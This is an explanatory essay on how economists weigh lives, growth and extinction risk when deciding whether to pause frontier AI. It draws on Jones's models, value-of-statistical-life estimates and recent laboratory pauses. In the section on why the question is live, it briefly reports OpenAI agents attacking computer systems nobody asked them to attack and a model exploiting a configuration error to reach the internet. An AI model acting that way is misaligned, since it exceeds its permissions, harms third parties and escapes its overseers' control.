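# Pricing Lives and Discounting the Future in Decisions to Pause Frontier AI

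## What is being weighed when frontier AI is paused

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day and the ones companies are training to replace them. A pause delays the next generation by weeks, months or years. If advanced AI speeds up economic growth and medicine, a pause also delays those benefits, and some people die before they arrive. But a pause may do a lot of good, because many researchers warn that a system smarter than people, and indifferent to what people want, could end human life. Economists already weigh deaths against money when they evaluate crash barriers or climate policies, and some now apply the same methods to AI.

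In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked under what conditions society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. He kept the question in the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). His models show how the answer changes with the assumptions, and he declined to offer a verdict of his own.

### Develop now, wait, or never build

A society that could build a powerful and possibly lethal technology can use it now, hold off for a time, or never build it. The choice affects how much people consume, how long they live and whether humanity survives.

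Developing AI now brings its gains soonest. Jones supposes that AI could raise growth to 10% a year, compared with the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years. He picks such a high figure to give AI the benefit of the doubt. After ten years of 2% growth, people consume about a fifth more than at the start; with 10% growth, they consume about 2.6 times as much. In another scenario, AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones weighs these gains against a one-time extinction risk, δ, which is the probability that deploying the technology kills everyone. He expects the AI that could transform living standards to also be the AI most likely to be dangerous.

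If people never build frontier AI, they are left with ordinary economic growth and ordinary medicine. They face no risk from AI but still face nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and they permanently give up whatever AI would have added.

Waiting postpones the gains. People can catch up on consumption later, but those who die in the meantime never receive the medical benefits. In Jones's scenario, the lower death rate saves one person in 200 each year, so waiting a year means losing that many lives. Waiting may also lower δ, if someone uses the time well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of keeping an existing model in use month after month. A pause in development removes the first danger while it lasts but leaves the second in place. Safety research done during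 the pause can reduce both afterwards, but Gan stresses that nobody has measured by how much.

Jones's 2023 models do not include the option to wait. He noted that delay may be best while the risk can still fall, and that his calculations apply once it no longer can. A finding that AI is too dangerous to deploy at today's risk is therefore compatible with either a pause or a permanent ban.

### Why the question is live

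In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Two developments had persuaded him. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones.

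The laboratories' own pauses have been short. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's own count of 11 days. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data) by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he says the delay is meant to improve security and alignment and denies that any incident prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model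 training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic will also trial a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones.

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that their September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (both quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

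A six-week postponement can delay AI capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that Anthropic's postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. He suspects that his group's model slightly underestimates the delay. The same modelling suggests that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. For a cost-benefit calculation, the delay in capabilities matters more than the number of days a training run is idle.

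Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. Amodei (2026) wants to slow down without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

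### One scale for wealth and survival

Economists compare a richer life with a chance of no life at all by putting both on one scale, called utility, which measures how good a year is for the person who lives it. Utility rises with consumption, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. An extra $1,000 does more for someone who lives on $10,000 a year than for someone who lives on $100,000. This is called diminishing marginal utility, where marginal utility is the utility that a little more consumption adds.

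Economists calculate expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. Suppose that a year of ordinary life has a utility of 10, a year of life with advanced AI has a utility of 12, and death has a utility of 0. A 90% chance of life with advanced AI and a 10% chance of death have an expected utility of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is higher than the 10 from ordinary life. If the chance of death is 20%, the expected utility falls to 9.6, and ordinary life is the better option. The two options are equal when the risk is 1 − 10/12, or about 17%. This is the risk cutoff, δ*, the extinction risk above which it is better not to deploy the AI.

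If every year of life is worth 10 points more and death stays at 0, AI still improves life by 2 points, but the cutoff falls to 1 − 20/22, about 9%. The cutoff changes because only life gains the 10 points. Adding the same amount to every outcome, including death, would leave it unchanged. Anyone who does this calculation must therefore decide how good life already is, as well as how much better AI would make it.

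Gains and losses also stretch over many years. Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which well-being counts for less only because it comes later. At ρ = 1%, a point of utility 50 years from now counts as e^(−0.5), or 0.61 of a point today; at 2% it counts as 0.37. The sum of all the discounted years is the present value. For a constant utility u in every year for ever, it comes to u/ρ, so 10 points a year are worth 1,000 at a rate of 1% and 500 at a rate of 2%. The 2 extra points from AI are worth 200 at 1% if they start today and 198 if they start in a year. (Economists mark down future consumption at a different rate, the social discount rate r, which the Ramsey rule builds from ρ, growth and the curvature of utility.)

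This calculation assumes a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who adds up everyone's well-being and chooses the option with the highest expected total. For N people who each enjoy u a year forever, the total is N × u/ρ. If the population grows at a steady rate n, Jones replaces ρ with ρ − n. With ρ at 1% and population growth at 0.5%, the total doubles.

The planner is a simplification that leaves out two things that matter in practice. The first is competition between developers. If OpenAI pauses and its customers can buy the same service elsewhere, most of what OpenAI loses goes to its competitors, so the planner would hardly count the loss. But if a competitor builds the same system in the meantime, the pause also adds little safety. The second is the view that extinction is especially bad. Jones points out that his planner treats the certain death of 10% of the population and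 a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad, because each person faces the same chance of dying. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk.

### The standard utility function

Jones uses a formula that is common in economics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is consumption per person, and γ, the utility curvature, sets how fast extra consumption loses value. Marginal utility is c^(−γ), so when consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before if γ = 1, a quarter as much if γ = 2 and an eighth as much if γ = 3. At γ = 1 the fraction would require division by zero, so we replace it with the natural logarithm, which has the right marginal utility of 1/c: u(c) = ū + ln c. Economists call this case log utility.

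The constant ū does the job of the 10 added points above. Jones sets the utility of death at zero. With γ above 1 the second term of the formula is always negative, so without ū every life would score below death. At γ = 2 and c = 1, for instance, the second term is −1, and a planner who used it alone would welcome extinction. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life in the United States today is worth six years of average consumption, which is about $40,000 a year; he takes the figure from the value of a statistical life (VSL), what a group pays in total to prevent one expected death. With today's consumption as the unit, the formula then gives these utilities:

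| Consumption (today = 1) | γ = 1, ū = 6 | γ = 2, ū = 7 | γ = 3, ū = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 4 | 7.39 | 6.75 | 6.47 |
| 8 | 8.08 | 6.88 | 6.49 |
| Without limit | no ceiling | 7.00 | 6.50 |

Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 points, however rich people already are. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so no increase in consumption can add more than one point to the 6 that people have today. Utility is therefore bounded, and ū is its upper limit.

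### The probability of extinction

These models don't estimate the probability of extinction, so the planner has to supply it. If the danger comes all at once, this probability is δ. If the danger builds up while the technology is in use, the models use a yearly extinction hazard, h. A hazard of 1% a year gives a 9.5% chance of extinction over ten years, and 2% a year gives 18%.

Published figures for the risk vary widely and often describe different events. In 2023 Jones wrote that experts disagree about the risk, and he used yearly hazards of 1% and 2% that he called "completely made up". In a worked example from the AI Futures Project (2026), which Gan adopts, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development runs at full speed for the year and a half between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Catastrophe here means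 an irreversible loss of human control, which might not kill everyone. If it did so half the time, δ would be 37.5%. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post of November 2026 says Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of "doom" at 15–25%, but cites no source and does not define the word. In his own essay of that day, Amodei says only that the right choices can make the risks "very small". None of these numbers comes from a survey of experts, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

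Amodei also rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how governments respond. His objection bears on any model with a single δ. It is easier to meet in a model of waiting, where the planner needs one figure for the risk today and another for the risk after a pause. The gap between them has to reach what economists would call a break-even risk cut, the smallest reduction in extinction risk that makes a pause of given length worth its cost. How large that is, and whether to develop at all, depends on these inputs:

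- the extinction risk if deployment goes ahead now, and how quickly safety research brings it down;
- the curvature γ and the constant ū, which together fix how much a richer life is worth next to being alive at all;
- economic growth with AI and without it;
- death rates with AI and without it, since a pause costs lives only if AI would have saved them;
- pure time preference, ρ, which sets the weight of later years against the present;
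- whether people not yet born count, or only those who are alive now or will exist whatever the planner chooses (the person-affecting view);
- the length of the pause, measured by the delay in what AI can do, and whether other developers keep building in the meantime.

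## How a statistical life is priced and applied to extinction

Jones calculates the value of a year of life from a VSL of about $10 million. That figure is based on the choices of people who accepted, or paid to avoid, very small risks of death, usually at work. Extinction is a large risk that everybody would bear together, so applying the figure to AI requires several further assumptions, some of them weak.

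### Wages, purchases and surveys

Suppose that 10,000 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the job during the year, and that each earns $1,000 more than in an identical job without the danger. On average one of them dies, and together they receive 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million for taking the risk, so the VSL is $10 million. Dividing one worker's extra pay by one worker's risk, $1,000 / 0.0001, gives the same answer.

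Real jobs never differ in danger alone. Economists therefore collect the pay of thousands of workers, match it to the death rates in their occupations and industries, and fit an equation of roughly this form:

wage = a + b × (risk of death) + (effects of schooling, experience, region and other features of the worker and the job)

The coefficient b is the VSL. If b is $10 million, an extra 0.0001 risk of death goes with an extra $1,000 of pay. Dangerous jobs are often also dirty or far from home, and if the data omit these conditions, b is too high because it includes the pay workers receive for them. Other errors make b too low. People who could earn more tend to give up some of that extra pay for a safer job, and those who mind danger least take the riskiest work for a smaller premium than most people would want.

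Purchases also show what people pay for safety. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) gives safer cars and bicycle helmets as examples. The third source is surveys. In an example from the Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation*, researchers ask 100,000 people what they would pay to lower their risk of dying next year by 1 in 100,000. If the average answer is $100, the group would pay a total of $10 million to prevent one expected death.

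Surveys can cover people who don't earn a wage. The Consumer Product Safety Commission gave this reason for relying on surveys to set a value for children in its *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (Federal Register, 2024). But respondents don't actually pay the amounts they state, and their answers often vary too little with the size of the risk. If they offer $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and only $120 to remove a risk twice as large, the first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second implies $6 million.

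### What US agencies use

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) values a statistical life at $14.1 million in 2026, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists yearly values starting at $9.1 million for 2012. Both departments raised their figures by adjusting a value from about a decade ago for inflation and real income growth, not because of new research on risk. The EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which is roughly $11.7 million after inflation, the figure given in The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026).

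In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules prevent by reducing ozone and fine particles, the two air pollutants behind most of the benefits it used to report. It argued that by giving single estimates it had overstated how much it knew. It said it would keep counting the emissions but would not value their effects until it trusted its models enough. Hubbell and Krupnick, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, reply that the agency had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades. They also point out that the EPA still gives a dollar figure for industry's costs and covers the uncertainty in that figure in six lines.

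Kip Viscusi, who helped bring the VSL into government more than forty years ago, told Newsday that a zero value for lives saved was "unprecedented". The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, replied to such criticism that the agency would still consider lives saved when it sets limits (ABC News, 2026). The law partly supports him, because the Clean Air Act directs the agency to set air pollution standards without weighing industry's costs against the money value of health (Mondaq, *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*, 2026). But a cost-benefit analysis treats a benefit with no number as zero. Anyone who leaves extinction out of a calculation about AI because its probability is uncertain likewise treats the benefit of preventing it as zero.

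In the second change, in February 2026, the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its 2024 guidance valuing a child's statistical life at $26 million, twice an adult's. In its notice in the Federal Register (2026), the commission objected that the evidence came from only four surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that the value would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday.

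### How far the estimates can be trusted

The range of official values has narrowed since the EPA's first guidance in 1983, whose highest figure was 18 times its lowest. The highest HHS estimate is about three times the lowest. Hubbell and Krupnick describe a 2025 review by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that compared 277 VSL studies from 49 countries. Reviews like this pool results in a meta-analysis. In one common version, which the OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* describes, analysts fit an equation that relates each study's VSL to income, age, the type of risk and the study's methods. They then enter the values for the population they care about to estimate its VSL.

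Pooling studies cannot remove publication bias. Researchers are more likely to report, and journals to publish, a clear wage premium for danger than a premium of zero or below. Small, imprecise studies are therefore published mostly when chance has made their estimates high. To detect this bias, analysts check whether the least precise studies report the largest values. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life Exaggerated?*, found that correcting for it lowers the average VSL from wage studies by 70 to 80%.

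In *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi (2018) disputes a correction that large. He argues that it comes from pooling only each study's preferred estimate, because the choice of that estimate can be biased. He got a corrected VSL of $8.1 million when he pooled every reported estimate, and $3.5 million when he pooled only the preferred ones. An economist could defend either figure, and a planner who uses the lower one will accept a much larger risk for the same gain.

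### From $10 million to six years of consumption

Jones's VSL of $10 million belongs to a 40-year-old who can expect to live 40 more years. Spread evenly, it comes to $250,000 for each year of life. Jones puts average US consumption at $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth 6.25 years of consumption, which he rounds to 6. This is the value of a life-year:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c)

In the formula v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c), the numerator is the utility of a year of life. Dividing by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, converts it to dollars, and dividing by c converts the dollars to years of consumption. For the standard utility function with γ above 1, this gives v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1). At today's consumption, where c is 1, setting v to 6 gives ū = 7 for γ = 2 and ū = 6.5 for γ = 3.

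The ratio should not fall below 1 because a person would give up one year's consumption to have another year's, an argument Jones credits to the economist Sherwin Rosen. The ratio is normally well above 1 because the first few thousand dollars of consumption, which buy food and shelter, do far more good than the last few thousand.

Jones (2025) uses a different ratio in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, dividing the same $10 million by consumption of $56,000 per person. This makes an average American's remaining life worth about 180 years of consumption, which over 40 years is a v of only 4.5.

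The two consumption figures seem to come from different years. Jones dates the $56,000 to 2023 but gives no date or source for the $40,000, which is about what Americans consumed per person in the mid-2010s, at the prices of the time. DOT valued a statistical life at $9.9 million in 2016, so the $10 million and $40,000 figures are consistent with each other. By 2023 DOT's value had risen to $13.2 million. Dividing that by $56,000 gives 236 years of consumption instead of 180, and a v of 5.9. Jones's v of 6 is therefore about right, but his 180 comes from dividing a 2010s VSL by 2023 consumption. DOT's 2023 value also supports his description of $10 million as conservative.

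The number of years by which the value of a life is divided matters as much. Kearsley gives less weight to later years of life. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 40.7 years that a 40-year-old can expect shrink to 23.1, so dividing $14.1 million by them gives $611,000 per year of life, compared with about $346,000 without discounting. Jones divides by 40 undiscounted years, although his planner also discounts the future. Discounting them with ρ at 1% would reduce the 40 years to 33 and raise v to about 7.6.

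| VSL | Years of life counted | Consumption per person | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 40 | $40,000 | 6.3 |
| $10 million | 40 | $56,000 | 4.5 |
| $13.2 million | 40 | $56,000 | 5.9 |
| $13.2 million | 23.1 (discounted at 3%) | $56,000 | 10.2 |
| $2.5 million (75% lower, for publication bias) | 40 | $40,000 | 1.6 |

An extinction hazard of 1% a year is equivalent to losing 1% × v of a year's consumption. If v is 4.5, the loss is 4.5%, and an AI that raised consumption by 10% a year would be well worth the risk. If v is 10.2, the loss is 10.2%, and the same AI would narrowly fail to be worth it.

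### From a tiny risk to a large one

To apply the VSL to a risk of 1%, Jones multiplies: 1% of $10 million is $100,000. Annual GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000, so the average American would pay more than a year's income to escape a 1% risk of death. Jones explains that income is a yearly amount while the $100,000 protects all the years that remain. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of income. (How much a society should then spend on safety also depends on how well the spending works.)

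Multiplying a $10 million value of a statistical life (VSL) by the risk of death is a reasonable approximation at a risk of 1%, but that risk is already outside the range of the evidence. The EPA notes that its rules change people's risks by at most about 1 in 1,000 a year, and that a VSL doesn't measure what anyone would pay to prevent a certain death. At a risk of 50%, the multiplication gives $5 million. Someone who earns $85,000 a year for 40 years earns $3.4 million in all, and could not pay $5 million even by giving up everything.

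Economists price a risk of death using two measures, which agree for small risks but diverge for large ones. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to remove the risk, so it is limited by their income. Compensation is the least they would accept to bear the risk, and it has no upper limit. Jones's utility function with γ = 2 and ū = 7 illustrates the difference. It gives u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so a year at today's consumption (c = 1) has a utility of 6. A person faces an immediate risk p of death and, if they survive, consumes the same amount every year.

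To remove the risk, this person would give up a share s of consumption for life, up to the point where a safe but poorer life is as good as the gamble:

7 − 1/(1 − s) = (1 − p) × 6, which gives s = 6p/(1 + 6p)

To accept the risk, the same person would need consumption to rise by a share k, where

(1 − p) × (7 − 1/(1 + k)) = 6

| Risk of death, p | Multiplying: 6 × p | Most they would pay, s | Least they would accept, k |
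|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 14% | 84% | 46% | 4,200% |
| 20% | 120% | 55% | no amount is enough |

At a risk of 1 in 10,000 the columns are the same, so agencies can define the VSL as a payment for safety and still estimate it from wages, which compensate people for danger. At 10% the person would pay 37.5% of consumption to be safe but would want three times today's consumption to take the risk. Above 1 in 7, or about 14.3%, no raise is enough, because utility cannot exceed 7 and a survival chance below 6/7 therefore gives an expected utility below the 6 that a safe life already provides. Under log utility some raise is always enough, but at a risk of 50% consumption would have to rise about 400-fold.

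The choice between payment and compensation as the measure depends on who is entitled to what. If people have a right to be free of a new danger, those who create it must offer them enough to make it worth bearing, but if developers have a right to build, everybody else must pay them to stop. Jones uses compensation in reverse, starting from a gain in consumption and finding the largest risk worth taking for it. In this example, a tripling of consumption justifies a risk of up to 10%. He uses the $10 million VSL only once, to set ū at today's consumption, and then calculates the cutoffs from the utility function rather than multiplying $10 million by a large risk. But we cannot learn from wage studies whether that function is still right for people who are several times richer and face a 10% chance of death.

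### When everyone faces the same risk together

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population alike, even though a worker who dies in an accident leaves a family, savings and a society that carries on, while extinction leaves nobody. With 8 billion people, either one means 800 million expected deaths, and expected utility is 0.9 × N × u in both cases.

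A planner who dislikes catastrophes could instead treat harm as rising faster than the number of deaths. If harm is the square of the share of people who die, the certain death of 10% has a harm of 0.1² = 0.01, and a 10% chance of extinction has an expected harm of 0.1 × 1² = 0.1, which is ten times as bad. This planner would accept an extinction risk of at most 1% to avoid the certain loss. With a power of 1.5 instead of 2, the limit is about 3%.

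It is hard to justify any particular exponent. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) examined such proposals and argued that no formula based only on the number of deaths should guide policy. The public's response to an accident depends heavily on what it seems to reveal about future dangers, and a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can alarm people more than a large train crash.

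*Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) showed that aversion to catastrophe also conflicts with fairness. Suppose a planner must choose between a policy that is certain to kill one particular person and a policy that gives that person and one other a separate 50% chance of dying. Many would call the second policy fairer. It leads to no deaths a quarter of the time, one death half the time and two deaths a quarter of the time. A planner who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths and still prefers the second policy accepts a chance of two deaths to avoid the certainty of one, whereas a planner averse to catastrophe would choose the first.

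In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents wanted to prevent extinction but did not generally find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population. More of them did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. This suggests that much of the case for treating extinction differently depends on how to count the people who would never be born, which is a separate question from how to add up deaths among the living.

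The VSL may understate the harm of extinction even to people alive now. Workers decide how much pay to demand for dangerous work expecting that their children will outlive them and inherit what they own, which extinction would prevent. The EPA notes that people will often pay more to reduce a risk when doing so protects others as well as themselves. Economists hesitate to add this extra amount to the total, because someone who cares about other people's safety presumably also cares about what that safety costs them. Grief could justify an adjustment in the opposite direction, since survivors would grieve if 10% of the population died, but extinction would leave no survivors. A planner who counted only grief would therefore rate the shared risk of extinction as less bad than the deaths of 10%.

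### Nobody agreed to the risk

Workers in dangerous jobs chose them, receive extra pay for the risk and can leave. The people who would bear the risk from frontier AI have not chosen it, and most have no say over the companies that build it. Critics of the calculation conclude that a price based on the extra pay willing workers accept cannot justify risking other people's lives.

Governments already use the VSL for dangers that nobody agreed to, such as dirty air. They usually defend this by arguing that a policy passes if its total benefits exceed its total costs, because those who gain could then compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. The EPA describes the test this way and adds that it ignores how gains and losses are distributed. This defense fails for extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Any compensation would have to come before the harm,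 and above some level of risk no amount may be enough.

A better reply is that Jones's planner takes only the risks that a typical person would take for the same gain. If everyone faces the same danger and shares the benefits equally, the same rule suits everyone, and they would presumably have agreed to it if asked. But people differ in how much risk they will accept. For a tripling of consumption, someone with γ = 2 accepts a risk of up to 10% and someone with γ = 3 only 6.9%, so at a risk of 8% the first would vote to deploy and the second would not. A person whose consumption does not rise, because the gains go to the owners of AI companies, has no reason to accept any risk. Income matters too, since poorer people have more to gain from growth. An elected government can settle such disagreements for its own citizens, but it has no authority to accept a risk of extinction on behalf of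 everyone else.

Supporters of faster development add that a pause also has victims who did not consent. If AI would have cured a disease, the patients who die during the delay never agreed to wait. A rule requiring everyone's consent would therefore block both the pause and the deployment. Many people still think exposing someone to a new danger is worse than delaying a rescue. If they are right, a planner should ask what people would accept in return for bearing the risk, which for a 10% risk is three times today's consumption. If the two are morally equal, deaths from delay and deaths from AI count the same, and the planner has to estimate how many lives AI would save.

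## Utility curvature and the extinction risk worth taking for growth

The extinction risk a planner should accept for faster growth depends heavily on the utility curvature, γ. Jones shows this with two models. In the first, the danger builds up as long as people use the AI, and the planner chooses when to switch it off. In the second, deployment either kills everyone at once or turns out to be safe. We assume for now that AI raises growth but not life expectancy. If it also lengthened lives, the planner would accept far more risk.

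### When to switch the AI off

Set today's consumption at 1. If the AI runs for T years at a growth rate of g, consumption rises to c = e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−hT), where h is the yearly extinction hazard. Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the danger happen immediately. T then measures how intensively people use the AI, and the survivors consume c every year from then on. For N people and pure time preference ρ, expected utility is

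e^(−hT) × N × u(c)/ρ

One more year of use brings a probability h of losing u(c), so it costs h × u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c), so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The planner continues while the gain exceeds the cost and stops at the consumption level c* where they are equal:

h × u(c*) = g × c* × u′(c*), which gives v(c*) = g/h

With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, for example, the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

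Neither the population nor the discount rate ρ appears in this rule. If there were twice as many people, extinction would kill twice as many, but growth would also enrich twice as many. Both effects last forever, so ρ scales them equally. The discount rate would matter if the danger came immediately and the growth took decades, because a planner who discounts the future would give less weight to the growth.

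A year of life is worth about six years of consumption today, so v has to rise from 6 to 10 before the planner stops. Under log utility, v(c) = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. In a lecture for Markus' Academy, an online series at Princeton, Jones compared this 55-fold increase to the growth of the last 2,000 years. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher. The planner stops after 4.5 years, at a risk of 4%. With γ = 3, v rises roughly with the square of consumption, and the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

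If growth is 10% and the hazard is 2% a year, g/h is 5. That is below 6, today's value of a life-year (v), so the planner never starts the AI. Starting is worthwhile only if h is below g/6, or about 1.7% a year. Curvature does not affect whether to start, because Jones sets v at 6 today for every γ, but it affects how long to continue.

| Yearly hazard, h | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
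| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% risk | 11 years, 5.3% risk | 5.7 years, 2.8% risk |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% risk | 4.5 years, 4.4% risk | 2.4 years, 2.4% risk |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 9.5% risk | 0.9 years, 1.4% risk | 0.5 years, 0.7% risk |
| 2% | never start | never start | never start |

Jones gives results for hazards of 1% and 2%, and the other two rows follow from the same rule. Under log utility, the planner takes a larger total risk when the AI is safer, because it is worth running for much longer. The total risk approaches 63% as h approaches zero. With γ = 2, the total risk never exceeds 5.4% at any hazard. The log planner gains surprisingly little from running the AI for 40 years. Utility rises from 6 to 10 for those who survive, but the chance of survival is 67%, so expected utility rises only to 6.7.

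People with different incomes would want to stop at different times. At half of average US consumption, γ = 2 gives a v of 2.5, so someone at that level would accept the 2% hazard that the average American refuses, and would want to run the AI until they consumed 86% of today's US average. Under log utility, v at half the average is still 5.3, and the same person would refuse the hazard too. Higher curvature makes people above today's average more cautious and people below it more willing to accept the risk.

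### When the whole risk comes at once

In the second model, consumption grows by 2% a year forever without AI. With AI it grows by 10%, but only if humanity survives a one-time extinction risk δ. If U is the discounted utility of each future, (1 − δ) × U(AI) equals U(no AI) at the risk cutoff:

δ* = 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI)

Jones sets pure time preference minus population growth, ρ − n, at 2% a year. With γ = 2, utility in year t is 7 − e^(−gt), and adding up all the discounted years gives

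U = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

The first term, 350, is the value of living at the utility ceiling forever. The second is the shortfall while people are still below it. Without AI the shortfall is 25, so U is 325. With 10% growth it is 8.3, so U is 341.7. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

| Growth with AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 12% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
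| 30% a year | 63% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

The rows for 10% growth and infinite consumption are Jones's own results. Infinite consumption is his extreme version of a singularity, in which growth accelerates until consumption passes every limit in a finite time. With γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. The formula for this case shows why:

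δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/(ρ − n))

Here v, today's value of a life-year, is 6, and g₀, growth without AI, is 2%. With γ = 2, the first fraction is 1/7, because people already have a utility of 6 out of a possible 7. The second fraction is 1/2, because ordinary growth would deliver half the present value of the remaining gain even without AI. Their product is 1/14, or 7.1%. With γ = 3, the fractions are 1/13 and 1/3, and their product is 2.6%.

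The cutoff also depends heavily on the VSL. For infinite consumption with γ = 2, it rises to 19% if v is only 1.6, as it would be after a large correction for publication bias, and falls to 4.5% if v is 10.2.

With γ = 1.01, the ceiling on utility is 106, almost 18 times today's level, so there is far more to gain. Under exact log utility, which has no ceiling, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones calls this "unappealing" and notes that much of economics uses γ above 1. But nobody expects AI to deliver infinite consumption, and an unappealing result in that case is weak evidence about the value of a tenfold rise in consumption.

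The choice of γ can reverse the decision to deploy AI for the same forecast. A commenter reported that Amodei puts the chance of "doom" at 15–25%. If a planner reads "doom" as extinction, this risk is below the 35% cutoff for near-log utility and 10% growth, so the planner would deploy the AI. For γ = 2, the cutoff is 4.9%, less than a third of the low end of that range, so the planner would refuse.

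### What people's choices reveal about γ

Economists can infer γ from how much people work. If wages double, an hour of work buys twice as much, but each dollar adds less utility because people consume more. With γ = 1 these effects cancel, and people work as long as before. With γ = 2 an hour of work adds only half as much utility as before, so people work less. Working hours in rich countries have fallen since the nineteenth century while wages have risen many times over, which points to a γ above 1. How far above 1 depends on how quickly work becomes more unpleasant as hours increase, which economists have to estimate separately.

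Insurance choices provide another estimate of γ. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of losing half of their consumption, an expected loss of 5%. To insure fully, they would pay up to 6.7% of consumption under log utility, 9.1% with γ = 2 and 12.3% with γ = 3. We can infer their γ from the premium they accept, provided they know the risk they face. Many people don't know it, and they also insure phones and suitcases at prices too high for any reasonable γ to explain.

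Tax schedules may reveal what legislators believe about γ. Suppose they want every taxpayer to lose the same amount of utility, and someone who earns $50,000 pays 10%. Under log utility, everyone should then pay 10%. With γ = 2, someone who earns $100,000 should pay 18%, and someone who earns $200,000 should pay 31%. But legislators have other aims, such as preserving the incentive to work, so a tax schedule is indirect evidence at best.

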